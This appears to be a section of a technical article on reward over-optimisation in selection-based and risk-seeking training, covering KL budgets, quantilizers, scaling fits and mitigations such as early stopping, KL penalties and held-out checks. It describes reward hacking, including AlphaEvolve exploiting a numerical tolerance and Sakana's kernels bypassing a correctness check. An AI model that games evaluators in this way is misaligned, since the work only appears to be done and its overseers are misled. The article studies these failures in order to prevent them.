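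Gui and colleagues prove that when the noise is Gaussian but its size depends on the true reward, tighter selection moves the average true reward of the selected outputs towards the level at which scores are noisiest. If bad outputs have the noisiest scores, extreme selection is worse than choosing at random. In their simulations of this case, best-of-n eventually got worse in four of six settings, including one where the score still ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly.

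## How repeated selection adds up to over-optimisation

A single round of selection can make an output more common only up to a limit. Training repeats the selection many times, and each batch comes from a generator that earlier batches have shifted towards high scores. The KL divergence from the original generator measures the total shift and can be used to compare training with best-of-n sampling.

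### Selection measured in nats

If each round refits the generator exactly to the selected fraction ε of its samples, each selected output becomes 1/ε times as probable. The KL divergence from the original generator is then ln(1/ε) nats after one round and t·ln(1/ε) after t rounds. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n−1)/n, which matches t rounds of refitting when n is about e/εᵗ.

| Rounds at ε = 0.05 | Surviving share of the original outputs | KL divergence, nats | Best-of-n with the same KL |
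|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 3.0 | n = 53 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 6.0 | n ≈ 1,090 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 9.0 | n ≈ 21,700 |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 12.0 | n ≈ 435,000 |

Repeated selection can apply strong selection pressure with relatively few samples. Three idealised rounds with batches of 1,000 use 3,000 samples, whereas producing a single best-of-21,700 output takes 21,700.

However, two selection methods with the same KL can give different average rewards. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 5 per cent average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 53 samples averages 2.27. The highest average any distribution can reach with a KL of 3.0 nats is √(2 × 3.0), or about 2.45.

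Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best-of-n formula gives an upper limit on the KL divergence, not its exact value. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that n samples almost never include the same one twice. If the samples are flips of a fair coin and heads is preferred, the true KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. Repeated outputs also reduce the KL divergence that truncation causes. If a generator has already narrowed to a few outputs, both formulas overstate how much further selection changes it.

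Real gradient steps are far smaller than idealised rounds. In the earlier three-output example, one update with a step size of 1 made the rare output about 15 per cent more probable. The resulting KL divergence was about 0.0003 nats, a ten-thousandth of that from an idealised round. But small steps can add up quickly, because the KL divergence between nearby distributions is proportional to the square of the distance between their parameters. Taking 100 steps in one direction therefore produces about 10,000 times the divergence of one step, while 100 steps in random directions produce only about 100 times as much. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly quadratically when they trained language models with PPO and no KL penalty. The number of updates is therefore a poor guide to the total shift, which developers have to measure directly.

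### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is an agent meant to limit harm by picking actions at random from the top-scoring fraction of a fixed, trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. This fraction is usually written q, and it plays the same role as ε here.

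The guarantee takes one line to prove. No action becomes more than 1/ε times as probable as before, so the expected value of any cost that is never negative grows by at most the same factor:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{\varepsilon}$$

Here D is the trusted distribution, Q is the quantilizer's distribution and c(a) is the harm that action a causes. The designer does not need to know which actions are harmful. If one action in 10,000 is disastrous under D, a quantilizer with ε = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a disastrous action in each decision.

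Taylor also proved that no other method with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. The guarantee requires each action a to have a probability of at most D(a)/ε. Under that limit, the expected score is highest when the highest-scoring actions get exactly D(a)/ε and the rest get zero, which is how a quantilizer assigns probabilities.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the result as a guarantee on overall performance. Suppose the score omits some harms but no benefits, and the omitted harms average k under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer's average true value is at least its average score minus k/ε. With normally distributed scores and k equal to 0.1 standard deviations, the guaranteed value is 0.90 at ε = 0.2, 0.06 at ε = 0.05, and about −37 at ε = 0.0025, which is equivalent to two rounds of selection at 5 per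 cent. These figures are for the worst case, in which every harmful action is among the top scorers. If harm is unrelated to the score, selection leaves its average at k.

The guarantee holds only if any benefits the score leaves out are limited. Some ordinary actions may have large hidden benefits that offset the hidden harms of others, and selection can discard the beneficial actions while keeping the harmful ones. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only imitating the trusted distribution directly has a guaranteed minimum. MIRI's summary gives a similar warning about distributions whose ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

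Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. Agents trained to maximise the score exploited it in all three. In one, a one-legged robot that earned points for leaning forward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers, which learned to imitate the top-scoring human demonstrations, had better true results than the maximisers on all three tasks. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, however, they did clearly better only on the robot task, when imitating the top 1%, and somewhat worse on the other two.

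### Why the bound weakens with training

One idealised round of top-fraction selection is a quantilizer whose trusted distribution is the original generator. Each later round starts from the result of the previous one, so the limits multiply. If each round keeps the top 5 per cent, an output can become at most 20 times as common after one round, 400 times after two and 8,000 times after three. An output that the original generator wrote once in a million attempts could therefore make up as much as 0.04 per cent of outputs after two rounds and 0.8 per cent after three. After five rounds the limit is 3.2 million times, which no longer restricts how common that output can become.

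Quantilizers have the same difficulty with repeated decisions, which MIRI's summary lists as one of their weaknesses. An agent that chooses separately from the top 5 per cent in each of ten decisions can make a particular sequence of ten actions 20¹⁰ times as likely as it would be without this selection. If the harm comes from the sequence and not from any single action, the bound for one decision gives little protection.

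Training on the top-quantile objective can also exceed a quantilizer's limit within a single round. A quantilizer keeps the relative probabilities of the selected actions, but weighting by R − q raises the probability of the highest-scoring ones relative to the rest. In the earlier batch of ten formulas, refitting the generator in proportion to these weights would give the best formula 78 per cent of the probability, which is 7.8 times its share of the batch. A quantilizer with ε = 0.3 could increase that share by a factor of at most 3.3.

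A bonus for staying close to the trusted distribution does not restore the guarantee. According to *When to use quantilization*, an agent that maximises a weighted sum of score and closeness tends to settle on a single action, which may cause unlimited hidden harm. Methods that alternate between optimising and imitating can end the same way.

### Two fitted curves

These bounds describe the worst case for selection. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured its effect on language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model scored pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer was always labelled as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised GPT-3 language models against the proxies and tracked the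 gold score.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. In both formulas, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so the formula cannot be right for very small d.

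Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They think α is lower than in the proxy's own curve because random error in the proxy wastes some of the selection. They attribute most of β to outputs unlike the proxy's training data, where its scores become unreliable. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation because it started from a higher gold score, but it peaked at almost the same KL.

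Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach its peak gold score, and far more to pass it. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked similar, although reinforcement learning peaked higher. They warn against using KL to compare methods, because a change unrelated to the reward adds KL without affecting either score, and a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

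The gold model was a stand-in for human judgement, so the experiment measures the gap between two reward models but not any gap between the gold model and what people want.

### Later tests of the pattern

Newer experiments have found the same rise and fall with other measures of quality. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured quality by whether answers were correct instead of using a gold model. They collected 512 answers to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems from each of three language models, and used a reward model to pick the best of n. As n grew, the reward model's scores for the chosen answers rose, but accuracy peaked and then fell.

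*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports this pattern for rubric rewards, which score an answer against a list of explicit criteria. On medical questions that differed from the training set, the true score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen, while the proxy score had risen to 72 per cent. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak. So explicit criteria alone do not prevent over-optimisation.

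The pattern is not inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, in which a proxy adds the same constant to every true reward. All its scores are wrong, but it still ranks the outputs perfectly, so stronger selection never lowers the true reward. The harm from selection therefore depends on which outputs the proxy's errors move up the ranking.

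Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible curves for the true reward as best-of-n and similar methods select more strongly. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. This result holds if the average true reward at each proxy score changes direction at most once as that score increases. They state it for any bounded true reward, which is too general. In the earlier example, where a bug adds 10 to the score of one output in 1,000, the average true value under best-of-n rises to about 2.3 at n = 100, falls to 0.9 at n = 3,000 and rises again to 2.5 at n = 100,000. Capping the true values at some large number would not change this pattern. Unless the condition on the average true reward holds, a decline at moderate n does not prove that a much larger n would be worse still.

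### How much selection the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparison data reduced over-optimisation, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the KL budget is K and the proxy learns from M comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

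$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits how far the generator can move, and the second limits how much the comparisons can reveal about which answers are best. Once K passes roughly log(pM), moving further cannot raise the achievable gain and risks exploiting errors in the proxy. By this rule, 500 times as much data supports only about 6 more nats, or two more idealised rounds at ε = 0.05.

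Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each number of comparisons, M, they recorded the highest true reward that selection reached. With noiseless comparisons, a curve based on √log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in this reward. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the comparisons were noisy, so the exact form is not settled. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse in every case.

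They tested best-of-n and exponential tilting, which multiplies each output's probability by a factor exponential in its proxy score, but did not train a policy. The formula also gives an upper limit on what a generator could gain, so it can explain a plateau but not, by itself, a fall.

### Comparison with the mean objective

If training ran long enough and never got stuck, the mean objective would also end with the generator writing only the highest-scoring output. So if that output scores highest because of an error in the reward, the generator would end up writing only that output under either objective. The argument that risk-seeking training is more dangerous depends on what happens earlier in training.

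The first difference is that the top-quantile objective amplifies scoring errors faster. It starts reinforcing a rare output with a mistakenly high score from the first step. The mean objective is slower, which gives some accidental protection because a run may end before it has amplified the error.

Risk-seeking training also relies on the scores that are hardest to get right. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared proxies that misrank different parts of the true ranking. When a proxy ranked the best 10 per cent of answers correctly and misgraded the rest, results were still close to optimal at moderate KL. When it misranked the best answers, results looked acceptable at low KL and then collapsed at higher KL. The analysis covers the mean objective with a KL penalty, so other methods can also depend on the top of the ranking, but risk-seeking methods depend on it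 from the first batch.

The damage is also harder to see in the average score. In the three-output example, the average reward hardly changed while the rare output grew from 1 to 5 per cent. If that output were worthless despite its high score, a developer watching the average would not notice the problem, even though it would be the top-scoring output in nearly every batch of 100.

However, the top-quantile objective gains less from making an error more common. Suppose the highest-scoring output is a mistake that the original generator makes once in a million attempts. The top-quantile objective reaches its maximum when that output has a probability of 5 per cent, which can require a KL divergence from the original generator of as little as 0.5 nats. The mean objective reaches its maximum only at 100 per cent, which requires 13.8 nats. The mean objective therefore has the worse endpoint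 if the trained generator is the product, but if only the best output of the search matters, 5 per cent is enough to spoil the result.

The table uses the bugged score from above to compare, at equal KL, training on the mean objective with idealised rounds that keep the top 5 per cent. With natural-gradient steps and a separate logit for each output, training on the mean objective is the same as exponential tilting.

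| KL divergence, nats | Top-fraction selection: average true value | Bugged share | Mean objective: average true value | Bugged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.03 | 2% | 0.69 | 50% |
| 6.0 | 1.95 | 40% | 0.88 | 87% |
| 9.0 | 1.65 | 100% | 2.04 | 100% |

Top-fraction selection does better than the mean objective at first because one round can make a bugged output at most 20 times as common, however high its score. But each further round lowers the true value, which is over-optimisation in the strict sense. Training on the mean objective raises the true value throughout, although most of its early KL divergence comes from making bugged outputs more common.

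The risk-seeking gradient does not have this advantage, because its weights grow with the reward. With small natural-gradient steps in the same example, bugged outputs fill the top 5 per cent at a KL of only about 0.15 nats, when the average true value has risen to about 0.04. At the same KL, the mean objective has raised the average true value to about 0.36, with 3.5 per cent of outputs bugged. This comparison is not conclusive either, because the mean objective does better on average value even when the score has no errors. The answer depends on the form of the update, the kind of error, and whether the average output or the best one matters.

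No published experiment appears to compare the true reward of risk-seeking and mean-objective training at equal KL. The closest is Gao and colleagues' comparison of best-of-n with ordinary reinforcement learning, but best-of-n does not train the generator. In Petersen and colleagues' square-root experiment, the risk-seeking version's best formula had a much lower test error than the mean-objective version's. Test error measures true quality, but the data were clean, the score was a good guide, and the comparison did not control for KL. Given Gao and colleagues' warning, a useful experiment would match the methods on proxy reward as well as KL, and report true values for both the average output and the best one.

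### Searches that exploited their evaluators

Several recent searches for a single best solution found flaws in the programs that scored their candidates. The three below kept high-scoring candidates and tried to improve on them, so they show what can happen when this kind of selection relies on a faulty score, although none used a risk-seeking policy gradient.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to write and modify programs and keeps those that an automatic evaluator scores highly. The mathematician Terence Tao, who worked with it on a large set of problems, described some of the ways it exploited flaws in evaluators in a November 2025 blog post. One problem asked for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. The evaluator accepted distances that agreed to high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve passed the test without solving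 the problem by placing many of the points in almost the same spot, where their distances differed by less than the tolerance. This tolerance would have been harmless for ordinary candidates, and it became a problem only because AlphaEvolve was searching for the highest score.

The Japanese company Sakana AI had a similar problem in February 2025 with its AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write GPU kernels. The company announced speedups of 10 to 100 times, but outside users found that one of the reported successes was about three times slower than the standard code. Sakana acknowledged that a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory had let some kernels bypass the correctness check. Selecting the most extreme speedups favoured these invalid kernels, because a kernel that skips the work can appear far faster than the hardware would allow a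 correct one to run.

The third case comes from a search over prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) found that one change to a prompt raised the score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt led the model to copy the expected wording but did not make it more precise at identifying defects, which was its actual task. In a separate incident, incorrect labels in the evaluation data meant that the score penalised right answers, so the search deleted correct compliance rules without having to find a rare loophole.

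## Ways to limit over-optimisation

Developers can limit over-optimisation by selecting less strongly, keeping the generator close to a trusted reference, improving the scoring function, or checking the top-scoring samples on a measure not used to select them.

### Weaker selection and early stopping

Selecting a larger fraction ε of the samples lowers the threshold, so more of them contribute to each update. In the earlier example, a bug adds 10 to the score of one output in 1,000. That output gets about 29 per cent of the total weight at ε = 0.05, 8 per cent at ε = 0.2 and 2 per cent at ε = 0.5. A larger ε also moves the generator less in an idealised round, by 0.7 nats at ε = 0.5 compared with 3.0 at ε = 0.05.

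Extra rounds can cancel this second benefit. Thirteen rounds at ε = 0.5 shift the generator by 9.0 nats, the same as three rounds at ε = 0.05, so a larger ε has to be combined with a limit on the number of rounds. A larger ε also brings the objective closer to the mean, which gives up some of the exploration that risk-seeking training is meant to provide. The case for raising ε rests mostly on arithmetic, since Petersen and colleagues varied it only to tune recovery on clean data.

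*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric account of when to stop optimising an agent that acts over many steps. It represents each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the policy's average reward is the sum of the frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A reward function is therefore a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further its point lies in that direction. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces and sharp corners.

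Suppose the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart. Training that starts inside the solid moves in the proxy's direction, and both rewards rise. When it reaches a face, it has to move along the face in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. The true reward may fall in that direction. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance and the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

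The stopping rule uses this slowdown. Training stops when

$$\frac{\text{gain in average proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} \;<\; \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert$$

Here θ is the largest angle the developer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward, and ‖R₁‖ is the rate of gain when the path heads straight along the proxy. If the path has turned by an angle φ, the rate is cos φ times as large. Some reward function within θ of the proxy starts to fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same condition as cos φ < sin θ. With θ = 30 degrees, training stops when the rate of gain has halved. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, but its theorem is correct.)

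Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and randomly connected states. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this reward because it stops as soon as the reward would fall under any reward function within the angle, even though it would still rise under most of the others.

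The rule also needs information that developers often lack. Its guarantee fails if the true angle is larger than θ. A developer who can occasionally measure the true reward can estimate the angle, but the action frequencies are hard to estimate in a large system. Risk-seeking training can also conflict with the rule, which tracks the average proxy reward. In the three-output example, the top-quantile objective lowers that average from the first update, so the rule would stop training immediately.

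Bastiani and colleagues list the lack of early stopping as a limitation of their symbolic regression system, which runs for 600 epochs although on average it finds its final formula much earlier. They want to save computing time, but early stopping can also limit over-optimisation. A longer run replaces the stored formula only if it finds one with a higher score, and on noisy data the new formula may score higher only because it fits the noise better.

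Plotting the proxy reward against the KL divergence from the original generator is a simple substitute for the geometric rule. Some flattening is normal even if the proxy measures true quality perfectly, because for normally distributed scores the highest possible gain grows only with the square root of the KL divergence. If the curve flattens more sharply than this, that is a reason to measure true quality before training further.

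### Anchoring to a reference generator

The KL penalty described earlier subtracts β times the divergence from a reference, which is usually the model at the start of training, as *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) notes. The gradient of the penalised objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(R(\tau) - \beta \log\frac{p(\tau|\theta)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} - b\right)\nabla_\theta \log p(\tau|\theta)\right]$$

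The penalty therefore lowers the weight of outputs that have become more common than under the reference, and raises the weight of those that have become rarer.

In risk-seeking training, subtracting the penalty from the reward before selection can also change which samples are selected and how they are weighted. Suppose the best formula in the earlier batch of ten, with a reward of 0.95, is 20 times as probable as under the reference, while the others have not changed. With β = 0.1, its penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or 0.30, which reduces its score to 0.65. The three selected formulas now score 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, so the formula that was best gets a weight of 0.05 and the former runner-up gets 0.10. If the program instead adds the penalty to the loss after selection, the same three formulas are selected and keep their original ranking.

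The penalty is easy to implement wrongly. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a language model for catalytic materials, prints the loss for each sampled answer as

$$-A\,\ell_\theta + \beta\,(\ell_\theta - \ell_{\text{ref}})$$

where A is the answer's weight and ℓ is its average log-probability per token. The reference term ℓ_ref does not depend on θ, so it disappears when the program differentiates the loss. What remains is −(A − β)∇ℓ_θ, which is the ordinary update with β subtracted from every weight. The paper reports that the penalty limits drift in practice, but code that followed this formula literally would have no anchor. The log-ratio has to count as part of the reward, as in the gradient above.

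Even a correct penalty may do no more than stopping training early. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, a stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not change the score at any given KL divergence from the starting model. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, so they set the penalty to zero in their other reinforcement learning experiments. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

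Unlike a quantilizer, a KL penalty limits only the average departure from the reference distribution. Kwa and colleagues proved that it may therefore give no protection when the reward is heavy-tailed. Both methods also depend on having a good reference. A language model already produces sensible text at the start of training, but a symbolic regression network starts out producing mostly useless formulas, so keeping it close to its starting point has little value.

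Some systems update the reference during training, which removes the limit on total movement. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training with a KL penalty tilts the reference towards high-reward outputs. At the optimum, each output's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(R/β). If that optimum becomes the new reference and training continues, the factor is applied again. After m stages,

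$$p_m(\tau) \;\propto\; p_0(\tau)\,e^{mR(\tau)/\beta}$$

which is what a fixed reference with a penalty m times weaker would give. Suppose the original scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 1. Each stage ends only 0.5 nats from its own reference, but after ten stages the generator is 50 nats from where it began.

Bastiani and colleagues reset their reference every five epochs, so their penalty limits how far the policy moves between resets, but not over the whole 600-epoch run. A moving reference can still be useful. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one to keep a model that gets more reward for short answers from suddenly losing its ability to reason. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) resets the reference late in training, when the model has to switch almost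 entirely to reasoning in a new language. Removing both the reset and the KL penalty substantially reduced performance, but the experiment does not separate their effects. Gao and colleagues also found that PPO's built-in penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, but they could not explain why.

If the reference model is updated during training, the reported KL divergence can stay small even when the generator has moved very far from where it started. Developers should therefore keep a copy of the original generator and track the divergence from that.

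### Penalising complex formulas

Weaker selection and anchoring leave the errors in the score unchanged, as do entropy bonuses and diversity filters. In symbolic regression, one error is well understood: a complicated formula can raise its score by fitting noise. Bastiani and colleagues address it with a reward based on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard statistical measure that weighs fit against complexity:

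$$\text{BIC} = k \ln S - 2 \ln p(\text{data}\,|\,\tau)$$

S is the number of data points. The complexity k is the number of tokens in the formula plus the number of fitted constants, so each constant counts twice. A lower BIC is better, so the reward is its negative. Bastiani and colleagues assume Gaussian errors with the same variance as the training outputs, which reduces the reward to

$$R = -k \ln S - S \cdot \text{NRMSE}^2 + \text{constant}$$

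Suppose there are 1,000 data points and the correct formula has an NRMSE of 0.100 because of noise. A longer formula that also fits some of the noise reaches 0.098. The usual reward, 1/(1 + NRMSE), is slightly higher for the longer formula. Under the BIC reward, the correct formula scores higher, because the better fit counts for only 0.4 while a single extra token carries a penalty of ln 1,000, or 6.9.

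The table shows what percentage of 119 physics formulas the system recovered with each reward. SPL multiplies the reward by η for each multiplication in the formula, and TPSR adds a bonus for short formulas.

| Reward | No noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| BIC | 41.6 | 30.9 |
| Fit only, 1/(1 + NRMSE) | 43.4 | 14.7 |
| SPL, η = 0.8 | 40.2 | 27.6 |
| SPL, η = 0.99 | 41.1 | 15.7 |
| TPSR, λ = 0.1 | 36.8 | 11.2 |

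At 10 per cent noise, the BIC reward more than doubled the recovery rate of rewarding fit alone. SPL nearly matched it, but only with a setting that suited noisy data, whereas BIC has no such setting. On a larger benchmark of 133 problems, also with 10 per cent noise, the full system recovered 29 per cent of formulas and the next best method recovered 17 per cent. AI Feynman had the highest recovery on clean data in the paper's results table, at 62 per cent, but fell below 1 per cent with noise. These systems differ in many ways, so the comparison of rewards within one system is better evidence for BIC.

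An overly strong penalty may cause the small loss on clean data. With 1,000 exact data points, a formula five tokens shorter than the correct one gets a higher reward if its NRMSE is below about 0.19, which is a poor fit for noiseless data. Estimating the noise from each formula's own errors, as many uses of BIC do, would favour the exact formula.

Correcting one known flaw does not always reduce over-optimisation. Language models often learn to write long answers because reward models favour them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction in methods that train directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. The correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality, but it did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Formula complexity is a better target for correction, because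 a formula needs extra tokens to fit noise.

When there is no complexity penalty, tracking the length of the best formula helps catch over-optimisation early. If the formula keeps getting longer while its fit improves only in the third decimal place, the search is probably fitting noise.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Developers often do not know in advance what a reward model gets wrong, but they can expect it to be least reliable on outputs unlike those it learned from. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of such outputs. They train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features. Its prediction error tends to be larger on unfamiliar answers, so the adjusted score is

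$$\text{reward} - \lambda \times \text{prediction error}$$

Curiosity-based exploration methods add the same kind of error as a bonus to encourage an agent to try new things, whereas Yu and colleagues subtract it and call their method "caution".

They tested it in best-of-n with answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell below gives the peak accuracy over all values of n, then the accuracy at n = 512, both in per cent.

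| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the reward model's curve rises and then drops by almost 8 points, while the curve with caution stays nearly flat after its peak. The paper describes the second curve as rising throughout, but its results show a fall of 1.5 points. Caution can't make up for a reward model that is poor at identifying right answers; on the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best.

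Part of the gain probably comes from formatting. The reward model gave higher scores to long, detailed answers, even when they were wrong or ignored the required format. Familiar answers usually followed the format, and Yu and colleagues note that the penalty filters out answers that don't. The gain also depends on which features the small network learns to predict. When it predicted the features of a random network instead, peak accuracy never rose above that of the reward model alone. A more powerful predictor also did worse, because it could predict the features of unfamiliar answers too.

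Yu and colleagues did not use caution in training, and there appears to be no published test of its use there. It would face a problem like that of the moving reference. A predictor trained once would penalise more and more outputs as the generator changed, including good ones. If the predictor kept learning from the generator's latest outputs, an exploit would become familiar and lose its penalty. When the goal is a record-breaking solution, a penalty on unfamiliar outputs may also exclude that solution. Other researchers have trained language models with penalties based on disagreement between several reward models, but Yu and colleagues cite evidence that combining reward models reduces reward hacking without eliminating it.

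Another option is to retrain the reward model on fresh human judgements of the generator's current outputs. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their fitted curve. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold score becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

By this formula, four stages would move the peak four times as far out and make it four times as high. That is optimistic, because it assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when k is large. Fresh judgements also don't reduce the part of the loss that comes from random error.

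When training uses only the best-scoring outputs, a developer can compare the prediction error, or the disagreement between reward models, on those outputs and on the whole batch. If either measure rises only on the selected outputs, selection is increasingly favouring outputs whose scores are unreliable.

### Re-scoring the winners

The highest scores in a batch are usually too high, because outputs with lucky errors are more likely to be selected. If the selected outputs are measured again, the new errors have had no effect on the selection. Suppose 100 outputs have normally distributed true values with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and each measurement adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The table gives the average results for the five highest-scoring outputs.

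| Rank | First score | Fresh score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The average falls from 0.79 to 0.64, which is the average true value of these five outputs. They are still better than the overall average of 0.50, but only about half of their apparent lead was real. In any one trial, the average of the five fresh scores would typically be within about 0.05 of the true average, so five extra measurements are enough to reveal the overestimate. If the developer then picks the output with the best fresh score, that score is also too high on average, and an unbiased estimate needs another measurement.

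Re-scoring changes the update only if training uses the new scores, and it detects only errors that vary between measurements. If a bug or a reward model's fixed preference caused the errors in the example, the same outputs would average 0.79 again, and finding the errors would require a different measure.

### Held-out data and expert review

*Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) re-examined a test of this kind by Renz and colleagues (2019). Renz and colleagues split a dataset of molecules in half and trained a model on each half to predict which molecules were biologically active. They used one model's predictions as the reward and the other's as a control score. One of the three molecule generators was a neural network that repeatedly learned from the best molecules it had just generated, much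 like risk-seeking training.

The reward rose during the search, but the control score lagged far behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues advised stopping the search when the control score stopped rising. This rule needs no assumption about the angle between proxy and true reward, but the control score uses data that could otherwise train the model that guides the search. The datasets were already small, with 667 to 842 molecules each and as few as 40 active ones.

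Langevin and colleagues found that the two models disagreed before any search began. In one dataset, even the molecules with the highest rewards, between 0.5 and 0.6, had control scores below 0.2. When they arranged the data or the models so that the two scores agreed on molecules held out from both, the gap during the search nearly disappeared too. They conclude that the original gap came from weak predictive models and that the generators need not have exploited anything. A developer can therefore measure the gap among the original generator's top-scoring outputs first, and treat only growth beyond it as a sign that training made things worse.

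The molecules were not necessarily useful even when the two scores agreed. Some of those from the neural network had repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds, which a chemist would reject at once. Both models learned from the same kind of data, so they could miss the same flaws, a weakness like that of the denoising benchmark.

Measuring a property that is not in the reward can reveal problems that the reward misses. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) trained a generator only on docking scores, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein. The generator matched the best scores of earlier methods with one fortieth of their evaluations, but its molecules were unreasonable as drugs. The best-docking molecules from three of those methods also scored only about 0.22 to 0.32 on an index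 of drug-likeness that runs from 0 to 1. The paper then added to the reward a requirement that a program find a way to synthesise the molecule. Adding a measure to the reward can improve the results, but that measure is then no longer an independent check.

The same happens more slowly to a held-out score that developers consult often. If they use that score to pick the best of 50 saved versions of a generator, they also select for the score's errors. Expert review is the check least vulnerable to this, but it is expensive, so it makes sense to reserve it for the final candidates and include a few unselected outputs for comparison.

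The most useful plot during training compares the average score of the selected outputs with their average on the independent measure. A constant gap is the normal result of selecting on a noisy score. If the gap widens because the selected scores keep rising while the independent ones stay flat, further training is only adding error.
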